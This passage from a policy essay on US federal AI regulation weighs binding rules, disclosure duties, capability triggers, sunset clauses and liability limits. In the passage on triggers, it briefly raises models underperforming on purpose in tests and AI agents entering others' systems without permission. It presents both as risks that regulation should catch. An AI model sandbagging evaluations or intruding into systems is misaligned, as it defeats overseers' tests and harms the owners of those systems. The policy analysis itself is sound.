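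Other Republicans want binding duties. Maloy co-sponsors the SAFE draft, and Hawley wants mandatory federal testing. Steve Bannon, a close Trump ally, has also called for federal action. Obernolte has changed his position considerably since 2025, when he supported a moratorium that, in Bullock's account, would have replaced state AI laws with essentially nothing. A year later he sponsored a bill with audits, incident reports and a halt power.

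Trahan, his Democratic partner, says their framework would deal with AI's threats "without smothering American innovation". Some in her party thought it too weak. A House Democratic commission on AI, led by Reps. Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The AFL-CIO union federation, the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed its preemption of state laws. So opposition to the draft is poor evidence of opposition to binding rules.

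Democrats have also resisted strict rules. When California considered SB 1047 in 2024, Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", and Governor Newsom vetoed it. They were objecting to one particular bill, though, and Newsom later signed a milder one.

Anthropic has gone furthest of the companies, drafting a bill and asking for a mandatory wait before new models help build the next ones. OpenAI's leaders have called for standards that keep people in control. A company gives up little by asking for regulation unless it asks for a duty that would restrict its own business. Anthropic's proposed wait would restrict its business, though its proposal to make the government ask a judge before blocking a release would protect developers.

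Industry groups are more sceptical. CCIA wants a single national rulebook to reduce costs. Chamber of Progress, another trade group, warns that thresholds based on the cost of computing could cover harmless systems and miss risky smaller ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. The criticism is fair, but it could also support a law that covers more models. The Washington Examiner found groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed to the June draft, so a sponsor who satisfies one may lose another's support.

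### Middle courses

Congress can make some duties binding and leave others voluntary. The four designs below are meant to do this, and a single law could combine them.

Lawmakers can require companies to disclose their precautions before requiring specific ones. California did this with SB 53 after its governor vetoed SB 1047. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the vetoed bill would have required annual outside audits and allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the maximum would have been $10 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

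Requiring disclosure first is cheap and gives officials evidence for later rules. But disclosure could remain the only requirement if legislators lose interest once companies have published something. Congress could prevent this by requiring the regulator to propose standards by a fixed date or publish its reasons for not doing so.

Congress could require reports from every frontier developer now and add duties as models become more capable, such as an outside test once a model completes half of a set of expert hacking tasks. This would let people who disagree about the danger support the same law. Suppose the test would cost a company $100 million in delay. A sceptic who sees a 10% chance that any model will reach that threshold expects the rule to cost $10 million. Someone who sees an 80% chance expects the test to be required soon, and both might vote for the law.

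For hacking, the bargain may come too late, because OpenAI has already concluded that Astra, given the right tools, meets the company's "critical" threshold. A trigger could still work for AI systems that run research without people, but it would have to work even when developers test badly or models underperform on purpose. A second trigger based on conduct would help. For example, the outside test could become mandatory whenever one of a company's agents enters someone else's system without permission, regardless of the agent's test scores.

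A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a set date unless Congress renews it. This reduces the harm from a bad rule, and it might persuade a legislator to support a rule they would never accept as permanent. The June draft included a sunset clause that would end its preemption of state laws after three years.

A good rule can expire because Congress is busy with something else. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about hacking, lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a fight over the federal budget. Congress revived it about six weeks later. A similar lapse in an AI law could leave a developer free to ignore a warning from its auditor.

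The three years before a law expires should start when its duties take effect. If a law took effect 18 months after enactment and expired three years after enactment, officials would have only 18 months of experience with it when Congress had to decide whether to renew it. It would also be safer to let detailed technical standards expire but keep incident reporting, employee protections and the halt power, so that officials still have the information they need to write better standards.

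**Reduced liability for firms that comply.** Congress could reward companies that meet a voluntary standard by protecting them from some lawsuits. Ohio did this for data security in 2018. A company that follows a recognised security framework, such as NIST's, can use that as a defence if customers sue it over a data breach. Compliance is optional, but companies that expect lawsuits have a good reason to comply.

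Full protection for frontier AI developers would be the kind of safe harbour Weil and Arnold warn against. A narrower offer would protect a complying developer only from *punitive damages*, the extra money courts award to punish very bad conduct. The mapping company in the earlier example could still recover its $4 million in compensation. The developer should lose the protection if it hid a known danger or gave its auditor false information.

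### Choosing between a pledge, a disclosure duty and a standard

Whether rules should bind depends on the risk, and the conditions in the table can conflict. Fully automated AI research, for example, could cause damage that nobody can repair, but testers cannot yet measure that risk well. In that case, Congress would do better to legally require that people approve the main steps of the research than to require a passing score on an unreliable test.

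| Condition | Favours a pledge | Favours a disclosure duty | Favours a binding standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Mostly the company itself | Customers who could choose better if they knew more | Strangers who cannot avoid it |
| Whether people can repair the damage | Quickly and cheaply | Usually, if they hear of it in time | Rarely or never |
| What testers can measure | Very little, and methods change monthly | Enough to compare companies | Whether a company meets a clear limit or follows a required practice |
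| What a company gains by cheating | Less than bad publicity would cost | More than bad publicity would cost, as long as it can hide the facts | More than bad publicity would cost, even when everyone knows |
| How soon the safeguard has to start | Within weeks | Within months | After officials have time to write and test the rule |
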